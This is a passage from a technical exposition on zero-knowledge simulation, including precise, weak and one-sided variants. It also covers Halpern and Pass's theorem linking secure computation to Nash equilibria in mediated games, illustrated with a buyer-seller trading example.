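Precise simulators avoid this by timing the attacker. In one of Pass's protocols, a prover convinces a verifier that two graphs are *not* isomorphic. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles its vertices and sends the result $H$, and the prover says which graph it came from. If the graphs were isomorphic, the prover could only guess. But a cheating verifier might send a graph whose origin it does not know and learn something from the answer. So before the prover answers, the verifier must prove, over $k$ rounds of random challenges, that it knows how to turn one of the two graphs into $H$.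 The simulator works as follows.

1. It runs the $k$ rounds once and notes the number of steps, $t_i$, that the verifier's program takes to answer challenge $i$.
2. For each $i$, it resets the program to the moment before challenge $i$, sends a new random challenge and stops the program after $t_i$ steps.
3. Once it has correct answers to two different challenges in the same round, it calculates from them how the verifier made $H$. It then knows what the prover would have said.

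The repeated runs together take no longer than the original ones, so the simulator needs only about twice the attacker's steps.

Repeating rounds makes the simulator very unlikely to fail, despite the time limit in step 2. Suppose the program takes longer to answer challenge $b$ than challenge $a$. The simulator fails if it sends $a$ first and $b$ second, but it succeeds in the reverse order, which is equally likely. So if the challenges are long, it fails in each round with probability barely above 1/2, and the probability that it fails 40 rounds in a row is about one in a trillion.

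A protocol can use fewer rounds if its simulator is allowed to be less precise. The simulator can send $n$ new challenges in each round instead of one. It then fails in a round only if the program answered the original challenge faster than all $n$ others, which happens with probability about $1/(n+1)$. With $n = 1{,}000$, four rounds are enough to reduce the overall chance of failure to one in a trillion, but the simulator may need 1,000 times as many steps as the attacker. The 11-cent attack would then cost about 110 dollars to simulate. Cryptographers would call this polynomial precision, and it would not preserve the equilibrium in the example.

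Halpern and Pass list two general results by Micali and Pass in which the simulator uses at most a fixed multiple of the attacker's computation. The first applies when the players have private channels and the attacker controls fewer than a third of the players. In that case, a protocol with this property exists for every function a mediator might compute, with zero error and no hardness assumption. The second applies to two players, needs a hardness assumption, and covers functions that give an output to only one player. The midpoint rule gives the price to both the buyer's and the seller's agents, so the second result doesn't cover it. It would cover a version in which only the buyer's agent learns the price, but the seller would then have to rely on the buyer to report it.

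### One simulator for every test, or one for each

The usual definition is *strong* simulation, in which a single simulator must work against every distinguisher. In *weak* simulation, the simulator can depend on the distinguisher and has to work against only that one.

Chung, Lui and Pass (2013), in *From Weak to Strong Zero-Knowledge and Applications*, show that the weak and strong versions of standard zero knowledge are not equivalent. Their counterexample assumes that some puzzles and locks can be solved or opened by anyone with a known amount of computing, but not with much less.

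In this protocol, the prover sends a row of locked boxes, and the number of boxes grows with the length of the input. Each box takes many times longer to open than the one before, and it contains the solution to a puzzle that takes longer still to solve. If the distinguisher's running time is known, a simulator can solve the puzzles for all the boxes that the distinguisher could open and fill the rest with zeros. But if one simulator has to work against every distinguisher, some puzzle in the row takes longer to solve than the simulator runs. A distinguisher that runs long enough to open that puzzle's box finds no solution in it.

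The counterexample works because, for any simulator, some distinguisher can run longer. If we fix the distinguisher's running time in advance, the difference between the weak and strong forms disappears. A proof is *(t, ε)-zero-knowledge* if no distinguisher that runs for at most $t$ steps has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. Chung and colleagues prove that if a proof has the weak form of this property for every polynomial $t$ and every $\varepsilon$ of the form 1/polynomial, it also has the strong form for every such $t$ and $\varepsilon$. The strong form's single simulator may take longer when $t$ is larger or $\varepsilon$ is smaller.

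The proof treats simulation as a game between two players, one choosing a simulator and the other a distinguisher. The simulator's score is the probability that the distinguisher outputs 1 on the simulated view, minus the probability that it outputs 1 on the real one. Suppose the real view is a single fair coin toss, and one distinguisher outputs 1 only on heads while another outputs 1 only on tails. A simulator that always writes "heads" scores $+\tfrac12$ against the first and $-\tfrac12$ against the second, and a simulator that always writes "tails" gets the reverse scores. A player who picks between these simulators with equal probability scores 0 against both distinguishers, because the output then has exactly the same distribution as the real view.

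John von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every finite game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If every mixture of distinguishers has a simulator that scores at least $s$ against it, then some mixture of simulators scores at least $s$ against every distinguisher. Weak simulation guarantees a simulator for each mixture, because a program that picks a distinguisher at random and runs it is itself a distinguisher.

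The theorem says that a good mixture of simulators exists, but a simulator also has to find it in a reasonable time. Chung and colleagues do this with a *multiplicative weights* algorithm:

1. Give equal weight to each of $n$ distinguishers, all with a time limit of $t$ steps.
2. Choose a simulator that scores well against the weighted mixture.
3. Lower the weight of each distinguisher according to how well the simulator scored against it, so that the ones it handled badly count for more.
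4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about $(\ln n)/\varepsilon^2$ times, then pick one of the chosen simulators at random and run it.

Step 3 requires real views, which a simulator cannot obtain. The algorithm instead uses the output of a simulator tailored to the given distinguisher, which is close enough to the real views.

For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the algorithm needs about 69,000 repetitions, ignoring constant factors. It performs all of them even if the attacker's run took only 1,000 steps, so the construction produces a single simulator, but that simulator is not precise.

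### The version that Halpern and Pass use

Halpern and Pass choose the weak order and also make the test one-sided. They require only that

$$\Pr[D(\text{real}) = 1] - \Pr[D(\text{ideal}) = 1] \ \le\ \varepsilon,$$

where $D$ is the distinguisher. They interpret an output of 1 as meaning that the attacker has learned something important. The simulator may make this happen more often than the real attack does, but not noticeably less often. In the coin example, the simulator that always writes "heads" passes the test for heads even though it is a poor imitation of a coin.

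This is enough for an argument about incentives. A game's payoffs depend on particular results, so they act as one specific distinguisher. If a simulated attack earns at least as much as the real one, and a player has no reason to run the simulation with the mediator, the player has no reason to attack the protocol either. The equivalence theorem makes this argument precise.

Chung and colleagues call the one-sided form *super-weak* zero knowledge and credit it to Halpern and Pass. The one-sided test is the same, but the full definitions differ. Halpern and Pass let the simulator depend on the probability distribution of the inputs, which Chung and colleagues allow only in a separate "distributional" version. Halpern and Pass also require precision, and their definition covers any function a mediator might compute, not just proofs. Their distinguisher receives an extra bit indicating whether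 the simulator stayed within its complexity limit, so exceeding the limit and imitating poorly both count towards the same $\varepsilon$.

Letting the simulator depend on the distribution of types suits a game in which all players know that distribution. If everyone is certain that the seller's limit is 60, the simulator may have 60 written into it, since nobody learns anything new from a protocol that reveals the limit. The simulator must work without being given the limit if it could be any number from 1 to 100.

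For the distributional version, Chung and colleagues prove that super-weak zero knowledge implies the strong form, and they state the loss explicitly. Suppose we want one simulator with at most 2 percent error against every distinguisher with up to a million logic gates, on inputs of 1,000 bits. Ignoring constant factors, we must start with a protocol that has a tailored simulator, with 1 percent error, for each distinguisher with up to about $10^{16}$ gates. The single simulator may then be about $10^{11}$ times as large as the tailored ones. This conversion is of little use to someone who must compare an attack's cost in dollars with its winnings.

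Micali and Pass's protocols don't need the conversion, because they already have a single precise simulator for all distinguishers. Halpern and Pass note that these protocols also satisfy the weaker definition, even if the measure of complexity includes the program's length as well as its running time.

### Losing deniability

If a single simulator works for every distinguisher, the protocol has *deniability*, meaning that its transcripts, like those of the graph isomorphism proof, convince no outsider. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that their definition does not guarantee deniability, and they leave open whether a game-theoretic definition can.

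In the locked-box example, deniability can fail because a forger must decide how many boxes to fill with real solutions before knowing who will examine the transcript. An examiner with more computing power than the forger expected can open another box and find zeros in a forged transcript. If the box contains a correct solution instead, the examiner has good evidence that the conversation took place. The one-sided test weakens deniability further, since a forged transcript may pass the intended test too often and look suspicious to someone who applies a different test.

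A precise simulator makes a visitor's denial more credible. Pass considers a gatekeeper who checks people's identity with a zero-knowledge proof and whose program usually takes $n$ steps but occasionally takes $n^{50}$. If forging a transcript takes $n^{50}$ steps, a gatekeeper who produces one after $n$ steps has plausible evidence that the visitor was there. With a precise simulator, the gatekeeper could have made the same transcript alone in about $2n$ steps.

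The buyer and the seller may care whether a transcript can be used as evidence. For example, the buyer's agent might show its transcript to a rival seller to prove what the first seller accepted. A game between the original two players doesn't account for how such evidence affects their later business unless the designer includes those effects in the payoffs.

### Tolerating larger errors

An ε-Nash equilibrium tolerates small gains from deviating, but two papers from February 2026 show that, for several kinds of general-purpose proofs, accepting a fairly large $\varepsilon$ does not remove the need for hardness assumptions. Both papers study a notion that is also called weak zero knowledge, but here "weak" refers to large errors, not to the order of simulator and distinguisher.

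Zero-knowledge proofs have three kinds of error. The verifier may reject an honest proof of a true statement (with probability $\varepsilon_c$) or accept a false statement ($\varepsilon_s$), and a distinguisher may tell real proofs from simulated ones with advantage $\varepsilon_z$. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues, 2026) explains that the task is trivial if the three errors add up to 1 or more. For errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, for example, the parties can use shared randomness to choose among three protocols. With probability 0.2 the verifier rejects everything, with probability 0.3 it accepts everything, and with probability 0.5 the prover reveals its secret.

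Any total below 1 requires *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse on random inputs, and on which much of cryptography depends. *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (Chatterjee, Li and Vasudevan, 2026) shows this for proofs that consist of a single message, which the verifier checks using a random string that both sides can see. The paper assumes that NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, contains problems that are hard in the worst case, meaning that every efficient method fails on some instances. Under this assumption, if every statement in NP has such a proof with $\varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_s + \varepsilon_z < 1$, then one-way functions exist. Chakraborty and colleagues prove essentially the same result by another route.

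Chatterjee and colleagues build the one-way function from the simulator. The function takes random bits, runs the simulator on them to get a shared string and a proof, and outputs the string and the verifier's verdict on the proof. Suppose that someone could reverse this function and that the verifier always accepts honest proofs. Given any statement, they could draw a fresh shared string and look for random bits that produce that string and the verdict "accept".

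If the statement is true, the search succeeds with probability at least about $1 - \varepsilon_z$, since simulated proofs resemble real ones. If it is false, the search succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon_s$, since success would produce a convincing proof of a false statement. For example, with $\varepsilon_s = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon_z = 0.5$, the search succeeds at least half the time for true statements and at most a quarter of the time for false ones. Repeating it would show which statements are true, contrary to the assumption that some are hard to decide. An earlier bound, $\varepsilon_c + \sqrt{\varepsilon_s} + \varepsilon_z < 1$, excludes this example because the left side is 1 even when $\varepsilon_c = 0$.

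For interactive proofs in which the verifier sends only random bits, Chakraborty and colleagues obtain one-way functions whenever the number of rounds is fixed and the errors add up to noticeably less than 1. Chatterjee and colleagues also cover protocols whose number of rounds, $k$, grows with the input, but they need the stricter condition $\varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_s + (2k-1)\varepsilon_z < 1$. If $k = 10$ and the other two errors are zero, $\varepsilon_z$ must be below 1/19, about 5 percent.

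So if NP is hard in the worst case, a designer who found such a protocol without any cryptographic assumption would have proved that one-way functions exist. One-way functions can be used to build four-message zero-knowledge protocols with negligible errors, secure against provers with limited computing power. Therefore, if the less accurate protocol exists, an accurate one does too. But these results require only that the simulator run in polynomial time, so the accurate protocol's simulator may still need far more computation than the attack.

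## How does the equivalence between simulation and Nash equilibrium work?

Halpern and Pass connect simulation, which describes what an attacker could achieve, to Nash equilibrium, which describes what players would want to do. They define a test for protocols that covers many games at once. Roughly, a protocol passes if, whatever the payoffs, players who would use the mediator honestly would also run the protocol honestly in its place. They prove that, under several conditions, the protocols that pass are essentially those with the weak, precise kind of simulator described above.

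### What a universal implementation preserves

In the games the test covers, each player $i$ has an $n$-bit input $x_i$ and may have extra information $z_i$. For example, a buyer's agent might have its limit of 100 as its input and a rumour about the seller's other offers as extra information. Honest use of the mediator, written $\Lambda$, means that every player sends the mediator its input, ignores the extra information and outputs the mediator's reply. Honest use of the protocol, written $\vec M$, means that every player runs its prescribed program and exchanges messages directly with the others.

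The test has four settings:

- The class of games $\mathcal G$ contains all the games in which the protocol has to work.
- The coalition set $\mathcal Z$ lists the groups of players that one attacker might control. A single program then acts for the whole group, and the game gives the group one payoff and one computing cost. A group can consist of a single player.
- The precision $p$ determines how large a fall in computing costs the equilibrium with the mediator must withstand.
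- The error $\varepsilon$ is the largest expected gain from deviating that the protocol may allow.

A protocol is a *universal implementation* of the mediator if, in every game of the class in which $\Lambda$ is a $p$-robust equilibrium, two things hold:

1. Honest use of the protocol is an ε-Nash equilibrium.
2. For every combination of types, $\vec M$ and $\Lambda$ produce each combination of actions with the same probability.

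The second condition rules out replacing the mediator with a protocol that players are willing to follow but that computes something else. In both equilibria, "no gain from deviating" applies to groups as well as to single players. The protocol must deter every group in $\mathcal Z$ that has no reason to deviate when the mediator is used, but it doesn't have to deter, for example, a pair of bidders who would gain by colluding even with the mediator.

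The definition constrains the protocol only in games where $\Lambda$ is an equilibrium. If the buyer's agent gains on average by understating its limit to the mediator, $\Lambda$ is not an equilibrium, so the definition requires nothing of the protocol in that game.

Honest use of the mediator must also remain an equilibrium under a $p$-speedup, whereas the protocol only has to be an equilibrium without the speedup. The mediated game needs this safety margin because replacing the mediator may use it up.

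*Strong* universal implementation adds a requirement about players who would rather not participate. Let $\bot$ be the program that reads nothing, sends nothing and outputs nothing. If $\bot$ is a $p$-robust best response for some group when the others use the mediator, then $\bot$ must be within $\varepsilon$ of a best response for that group when the others run the protocol. Otherwise, the protocol might attract players who have no interest in the mediator's service but could gain by attacking the protocol.

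Game theorists already had a similar notion. In *Universal Mechanisms*, Forges (1990) constructed a single scheme of plain conversation that can replace any mediator in every game with private information and at least four players. Any outcome the players can reach with a mediator is also a *correlated equilibrium* payoff of the game in which they talk before playing. In a correlated equilibrium, a chance device gives each player a private signal before play, as in the game of Chicken above, and no player gains by departing from the strategy based on those signals. Forges adds that a similar result holds for Nash equilibrium.

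Halpern and Pass adopt the idea that one protocol should work for all games, but they add computing costs and coalitions. They also replace the construction of a protocol with a test that any protocol, including one for two players, can pass or fail.

### The easy case, where computing is free

Suppose that payoffs don't depend on computing costs, that only one player deviates, and that the protocol has perfect security. Then it preserves every equilibrium, and the proof takes a few lines. Let $A$ be any program that a player might run instead of the honest one. Perfect security provides a simulator $S$ that deals only with the mediator and gives everyone's outputs exactly the same distribution. Since payoffs depend only on types and outputs, $S$ earns what $A$ earns, and

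$$U(A) = U(S) \le U(\Lambda) = U(\vec M).$$

The inequality holds because $\Lambda$ is an equilibrium, so no program gets a higher payoff with the mediator than using it honestly does. The last equality holds because the honest protocol and the mediator produce the same outputs. With statistical security, the outputs may differ slightly, and the player may gain up to $\varepsilon$ if payoffs are between 0 and 1.

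The converse does not hold. Suppose the mediator takes a secret $x$ from Alice and gives Bob $f(x)$, where $f$ is one-to-one, easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. Now consider a protocol in which Alice sends Bob $x$ itself and Bob computes $f(x)$. If Bob can compute as much as he likes without lowering his payoff, this does no harm, because he could have worked out $x$ from $f(x)$ anyway. The protocol therefore preserves every equilibrium in games where computing doesn't lower payoffs, but it is not cryptographically secure, because it reveals $x$ to Bob.

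### Privacy without a privacy condition

Once payoffs can depend on how much a player computes, a suitable game shows that the careless protocol fails. Suppose Bob earns 0.1 for outputting $f(x)$ and 1 for outputting $x$, but loses everything if he computes for long enough to have a real chance of reversing $f$. With the mediator, Bob does best to output $f(x)$. In the careless protocol, he can read $x$ in Alice's message, output it and earn 1. Honest play is no longer an equilibrium, so the protocol is not a universal implementation.

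The definition covers every game, including those that reward a player for having somebody else's secret, so it addresses privacy without mentioning it. In the 2010 version of their paper, Halpern and Pass say that privacy and correctness come "for free". For correctness, the relevant game rewards the buyer's agent whenever the seller's agent accepts a price below the seller's limit. The mediator would never cause this when the seller is honest, so a protocol fails the test if a cheating buyer can make it happen.

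Halpern and Pass explain the argument informally from the side of the player whose secret leaks, who would not want to run the protocol. In the formal definition, the equilibrium fails because the other player, Bob, can get a higher payoff by using the secret than by following the protocol. Payoffs depend on the players' types, their actions and the complexity of their computations, so a secret that Bob receives but never uses affects nobody's payoff.

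A protocol must satisfy the definition in every game of the class, so a designer can't excuse a leak by arguing that nobody would value the information. Someone who relies on the guarantee also doesn't need to know what the other side wants, as long as honest use of the mediator would have been a robust equilibrium.

### The theorem and its conditions

Suppose a protocol computes a function $f$, meaning that honest players get exactly the outputs the mediator would have given them. The theorem states that the protocol is a weak secure computation of $f$ with precision $p$ and statistical error $\varepsilon$ if and only if it is a strong universal implementation of the mediator with the same $p$, $\varepsilon$ and coalition set. This equivalence holds under conditions on the games, the computing costs, the precision and the mediator.

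The games must be *normalised*, so that every payoff lies between 0 and 1. If a coalition's best and worst outcomes are a million dollars apart, an error of 0.001 allows an expected gain of 1,000 dollars. The allowed gain grows with the stakes, and the theorem does not apply to a game with unlimited stakes.

They must also be *monotone*, meaning that a coalition never benefits from using more computing itself if everything else stays the same. An agent whose operator earns a commission on the computing the agent uses would violate this condition. Finally, players may choose any program that eventually stops, and all games in the class use the same complexity functions.

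The computation for honest play must reduce a player's payoff by the same amount with and without the mediator, whatever the inputs. Suppose that honest players win 0.50 before this reduction and that a player who stays out gets 0.45. If using the mediator reduces the payoff by nothing but running the protocol reduces it by 0.10, players would use the mediator but refuse to run the protocol, even if it is perfectly secure, because running it would leave them with only 0.40. If every saved step raised a player's payoff, the honest program would also have to be the fastest possible program for its task, and researchers can prove that for very few programs.

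Halpern and Pass offer two ways to satisfy the condition. One is to measure computation coarsely, so that, for example, the first $T$ steps don't count or $n^2$ steps count as one unit. The other is to deduct as much utility for using the mediator as for running the protocol. In the example, using the mediator would then be worth only 0.40, so staying out would be better in both settings and there would be no equilibrium for the protocol to preserve.

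The complexity measure must be *output-invariant*, which means a program can copy its view into its output, or remove it again, without becoming more complex. Only the step from games to simulators uses this condition. Halpern and Pass concede that it may look artificial, but argue that a coarse measure should ignore such copying.

The precision must be *homogeneous*, meaning that $p(n,0) = 0$. Only $\bot$ has zero complexity, so the simulator for an attacker who does nothing must also do nothing. The 2010 version instead requires that, if some players stay silent, the protocol gives the others the outputs that the mediator would give them if it received empty inputs from the silent players. Halpern and Pass know of no natural protocol for secure computation that violates this condition.

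The mediator takes one message from each player and returns one to each, so the theorem does not directly cover a mediator who manages several rounds of offers and counter-offers. The theorem also assumes that all players act in step, so the mediator can notice a missing message. If messages can take arbitrarily long, nobody can tell a slow player from a silent one, and replacing a mediator may require more players. Geffner and Halpern (2021), in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*, studied equilibria in which no $k$ players can raise their own payoffs and no $t$ players can lower anyone else's. More than $4(k+t)$ players can always replace the mediator, but $4(k+t)$ or fewer cannot do so for some of these equilibria. For $k = t = 1$, the general guarantee requires at least nine players.

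Halpern and Pass note that, if computation is measured coarsely enough, Micali and Pass's error-free protocols against attackers who control fewer than a third of the players meet all the conditions and are therefore strong universal implementations.

### From a profitable attack to a profitable simulation

Halpern and Pass argue by contradiction that security preserves equilibria. They assume that an attack on the protocol benefits the attacker, and construct a deviation that benefits the attacker in the game with the mediator.

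In the following example, a coalition's payoff is its winnings minus 0.001 for each unit of computing it uses. The error is 0.02 and the precision is $2t$, so the simulator may use up to twice as much computing as the attack.

| Program | Winnings | Cost in units | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest play, with the mediator or the protocol | 0.51 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Attack on the protocol | 0.70 | 100 | 0.60 |
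| Simulator with the mediator, original costs | 0.68 | 200 | 0.48 |
| Simulator with the mediator, after a twofold speedup | 0.68 | 100 | 0.58 |

The attack $A$ gains 0.10, far more than the error allows. The proof turns it into a profitable deviation in four steps.

1. Turn the payoff formula into a distinguisher $D$. Given the types, the outputs and the attacker's view $v$, $D$ calculates what the coalition would earn if its cost were $\mathscr C(A, v)$, the cost of the attack in that view. A distinguisher can output only 0 or 1, so $D$ outputs 1 with a probability equal to the payoff. In real executions, it therefore outputs 1 with probability 0.60.
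2. Apply the definition of security. It provides a simulator $S$ for this attack and this distinguisher, such that $D$ outputs 1 in ideal executions with probability at least $0.60 - 0.02 = 0.58$.
3. Correct the costs. $D$ charged the simulator 100 units, but running it takes 200. So consider a second game, identical to the first except that the simulator costs only as much as the attack does in the view that the simulator outputs. Because the simulator is precise, this change is at most a $p$-speedup.
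4. Compare payoffs in the second game. The simulator earns at least 0.58, and honest use of the mediator still earns 0.50, because its cost has not changed. So honest use is not an equilibrium in the second game, which contradicts the assumption that it was a $p$-robust equilibrium in the original.

If $\tilde U$ denotes expected payoffs in the second game, the whole argument fits on one line:

$$\tilde U(S) \ge \Pr[D(\text{ideal})=1] \ge \Pr[D(\text{real})=1] - \varepsilon = U(A) - \varepsilon > U(\vec M) = U(\Lambda) = \tilde U(\Lambda).$$

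The third row of the table shows why the theorem needs robustness. At the original costs, the simulator earns 0.48, less than honest play, so honest use of the mediator could be an ordinary equilibrium even though attacking the protocol earns more than following it. Such an equilibrium has too small a margin to survive when the protocol replaces the mediator.

The first inequality in the chain has to hold in every run, including those where the simulator uses less computation than the attack it imitates. Increasing the simulator's computation to match would not be a speedup, so the proof leaves it unchanged, and monotonicity ensures that using less computation doesn't reduce the payoff. If the simulator exceeds its limit, $D$ outputs 0, and the actual payoff can't be lower because the game is normalised.

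The same argument, with $\bot$ in place of honest play, proves the additional requirement of strong universal implementation.

### From an attack without a simulator to a game

For the other direction, Halpern and Pass start with a protocol that is not secure and construct a game in which it fails. For example, suppose a mediator uses a fixed price of 80 and tells a buyer and a seller only whether both accept it. The seller's limit is a whole number from 1 to 100, with all values equally likely. In an insecure protocol that replaces the mediator, the seller's agent announces this limit, and the buyer's agent then says whether it accepts the price. Let the distinguisher output 1 if the buyer's view contains the seller's true limit, which it always does in the real execution.

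With the mediator, the buyer's agent can learn at most whether the limit is above 80. If it isn't, a simulator that guesses the limit is right one time in 80, and otherwise one time in 20. The best possible simulator therefore succeeds with probability

$$d = 0.8 \cdot \tfrac{1}{80} + 0.2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{20} = 0.02,$$

however much it computes.

In general, let $A$ be an attack that no simulator can imitate well enough for some distinguisher $D$ and some distribution of inputs. Let $d$ be the highest probability with which any simulator can both stay within its cost limit and make $D$ output 1, or the value that the simulators approach if there is no highest one. The constructed game pays the attacking coalition as follows, and gives every other coalition nothing:

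- If the coalition does nothing, it receives $d$.
- If it outputs a view at a cost no higher than the attack's cost in that view, it receives the probability that $D$ outputs 1.
- In all other cases, it receives 0.

Against the mediator, the coalition can earn a payoff other than $d$ or 0 only by producing a convincing view with acceptable complexity, which is the simulator's task. By the definition of $d$, no program earns more than $d$ on average, so doing nothing is a best response. Doing nothing is still a best response after a $p$-speedup, because any program that meets the complexity condition only because of the speedup originally had complexity at most $p$ applied to the attack's complexity, and so was already within the simulator's limit.

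The coalition can run the attack against the protocol and output its view, which output-invariance lets it do without an extra penalty. It then earns more than $d + \varepsilon$ (in the example, 1 instead of 0.02). Doing nothing is no longer within $\varepsilon$ of a best response, so the protocol is not a strong universal implementation.

The strong form is necessary here because the ordinary definition would not apply. Honest players don't output their views, so they earn nothing in this game, and $\Lambda$ is not an equilibrium even with the mediator. The game has to reward some simple alternative to attacking, and doing nothing is the only one that can be identified from its complexity alone.

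An attacker may simply stay silent. In a badly designed protocol, a buyer's agent that sends nothing might leave the seller's agent waiting forever, whereas the mediator would fill in a default input and reply. Halpern and Pass use a game in which the payoff for silence is the probability that $D$ outputs 1, and the payoff for every other program is what silence would get on average with the mediator. Honest play is then an equilibrium with the mediator but not in the protocol, where silence has a higher payoff, so the protocol fails even the ordinary definition.

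These games are artificial because real markets don't pay traders for handing over a transcript that an algorithm then grades. An insecure protocol may therefore still be safe in every game that people will play with it. The proof shows that a guarantee for all games in the class requires a simulator. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that this can look like a negative result, since assuming rational attackers instead of malicious ones doesn't make protocols easier to design unless the designer can rule out some of the games.

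### Why "if and only if" is in quotation marks

Halpern and Pass put quotation marks around "if and only if" because the error can increase slightly in the step from games to simulators. This can happen when there are infinitely many possible simulators and none is the best.

Suppose that longer and longer simulator programs make the distinguisher output 1 with probability 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, without ever reaching 0.5. Suppose also that the attack achieves 0.51 and the permitted error is 0.01. The attack beats every simulator by more than 0.01, so the protocol is not secure with that error. But in the constructed game, doing nothing earns $d = 0.5$, so the attack gains exactly 0.01. The permitted error allows that gain, so the game doesn't show that the protocol is insecure.

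They prove that a strong universal implementation with error $\varepsilon'$ is a weak secure computation with error $\varepsilon$, for every $\varepsilon$ larger than $\varepsilon'$. The gap between the two errors disappears if only finitely many programs have a cost below any given bound, as when the cost includes the length of the program, because one of the simulators is then the best. The error stays the same in the direction from simulators to games.

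### When players have limited computing power

The theorem above is about statistical security, which two agents who distrust each other generally can't achieve. Halpern and Pass therefore also prove a computational version.

It limits programs and payoffs by a polynomial $T$. On inputs of length $n$, players may use only programs with at most $T(n)$ logic gates, and a circuit of that size must be able to calculate the payoffs. The complexity functions and the precision must also be feasible to calculate. The theorem then states that a protocol is a weak secure computation with computational precision $p$ if and only if, for every polynomial $T$, it is a strong universal implementation for the games limited by $T$, with some negligible error $\varepsilon$. The equivalence needs no quotation marks this time, since a tiny increase in the error doesn't matter when the error only has to be negligible.

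The proof follows the same steps, but the distinguisher must now be feasible to run. In the direction from security to equilibrium, the distinguisher calculates the coalition's payoff and the cost of the attack, so both must be feasible to calculate. The class therefore excludes a game that pays out only if someone could break the transcript's encryption with far more than $T(n)$ gates.

In the other direction, the payoff in the constructed game is the probability that a distinguisher outputs 1. Halpern and Pass don't know how to calculate this probability exactly in feasible time, so they estimate it by running the distinguisher repeatedly. About 26,500 runs are enough to get within 0.01 of the true probability with 99 percent confidence, and an error this small doesn't hide an attacker's gain if the gain is large enough to matter.

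The error may differ for each $T$. Suppose the best attack is to guess an $n$-bit key, with one guess per gate, so it succeeds with probability $T(n)/2^n$. For $n = 128$, the error is $2^{-107}$ if $T(n) = n^3$ and $2^{-58}$ if $T(n) = n^{10}$. Both errors are negligible as $n$ grows. To calculate such figures for a real protocol, a designer needs a numerical estimate of how hard the underlying problem is.

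Limits on secure computation also apply to universal implementation. Halpern and Pass conclude that because secure computation for two players generally has an error above zero, so does any universal implementation for the widest classes of two-player games.

The computational theorem also covers ordinary secure computation, which does not require precision in each run. For this case, Halpern and Pass define a program's complexity as its length plus its worst-case running time on inputs of the given length. The complexity is then the same in every run, and precision reduces to the usual limit on how much more a simulator may compute than the attacker. Roughly, weak secure computation in the ordinary sense is equivalent to strong universal implementation in games that penalize players for this worst-case complexity.

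In such a game, the attack that wins 5 dollars but occasionally takes 1,000,000 steps costs 10 dollars every time. It loses money just as its simulator does, so the ordinary definition is enough. That definition gives no guarantee against an agent that rents computing by the second and pays for slow runs only when they happen.

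## What does the guarantee leave open about incentives?

A simulation proof limits the damage that a buyer's agent can do, whether the agent is greedy, spiteful or faulty. The equilibrium result also guarantees that agents have no reason to deviate from the protocol, but only in games where honest use of the mediator was already a $p$-robust equilibrium. An agent that would lie to a perfectly trustworthy mediator will lie in the protocol too, which does not violate the theorem.

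Katz, in *Bridging Game Theory and Cryptography*, calls the cryptographic and game-theoretic approaches incomparable. Cryptographers assume that some parties follow their instructions, and protect them against everyone else. Game theorists don't rely on anyone to act against their own interest, but they also don't require a protocol to withstand behaviour that would hurt whoever tries it. The equivalence theorem connects the two approaches across a whole class of games, but anyone deploying a protocol has to check the theorem's premise for their particular game.

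### Would the agents be honest with the mediator?

In the trading example, suppose that the buyer's limit $v$ and the seller's limit $c$ are independent and lie between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Leave computing costs aside for now. Under the midpoint rule, if the seller's agent truthfully reports $c$ and the buyer's agent reports $r$, they trade whenever $c$ is at most $r$, at the price $(r+c)/2$. The buyer's average profit is

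$$\int_0^r \left(v - \frac{r+c}{2}\right) dc = vr - \tfrac{3}{4}r^2.$$

A higher report brings more trades but raises the price of each one. The best report is $r = 2v/3$. With $v = 0.9$, the buyer's agent earns 0.27 on average by reporting 0.6, compared with 0.2025 by reporting truthfully. Averaged over all limits, the agent earns 1/9 by shading its report this way, compared with 1/12 by reporting truthfully.

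So the premise fails in this game. The error $\varepsilon$ doesn't change this, because it applies to the protocol and not to the equilibrium with the mediator. Deducting for computation would make the premise hold only if multiplying by two-thirds lowered the buyer's payoff by at least 1/36 on average, the difference between 1/9 and 1/12.

Although the seller can't count on the buyer's agent to be honest, the simulation proof limits the agent's earnings to what it could have earned by lying to the mediator. Against a truthful seller, that amount is at most 1/9 on average, apart from the error.

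A seller's agent has the same reason to exaggerate. In one equilibrium, the buyer's agent reports $2v/3 + 1/12$ and the seller's agent reports $2c/3 + 1/4$, so they trade only if $v$ exceeds $c$ by at least 1/4. If the buyer's limit is 0.7 and the seller's is 0.5, the agents report 0.55 and about 0.58, and they miss a trade that would have benefited both sides.

The designer could instead choose a mediator that fixes the price at 1/2 and asks each agent only whether it accepts. An agent's answer then can't affect the price, so the truthful answer is best whatever the other agent does. But the fixed price prevents more good trades than the shading did. The table gives the expected surplus, where the surplus is $v - c$ when a trade happens and 0 when it doesn't.

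| Mediator's rule | Agents' reports | Equilibrium? | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | Truthful | No | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| Midpoint | Shaded by both | Yes | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Truthful | Yes | 1/8 = 0.125 |

Once the game counts computing costs again, the fixed-price equilibrium must also be robust. Suppose the cost measure is so coarse that honest use of the mediator costs one unit. Costs are whole numbers and only doing nothing costs 0, so no speedup can bring the cost of any other program below one unit. Doing nothing saves that unit but gives up the 1/16 that each agent earns on average from honest trading. Honesty is therefore a $p$-robust equilibrium for every $p$, as long as one unit of computing lowers the payoff by no more than 1/16.

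We can also keep the midpoint rule by defining the buyer's input as its shaded report and counting its true limit as what Halpern and Pass call additional information. "Honest" use of the mediator then means sending the shaded report. This is an equilibrium, so a secure protocol preserves it, along with the shading and the lost trades.

Shading doesn't even keep the limits private. If the seller's agent reported 0.45 and the price is about 0.567, it can work out that the buyer's agent reported about 0.683, then reverse the formula to get the buyer's true limit of 0.9.

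### Other equilibria of the same game

When the premise does hold, following the protocol is an equilibrium, but there may be others. Under the fixed-price rule, if the seller's agent always refuses to trade, the buyer's agent loses nothing by always refusing too. Never trading is therefore also an equilibrium, with or without the mediator.

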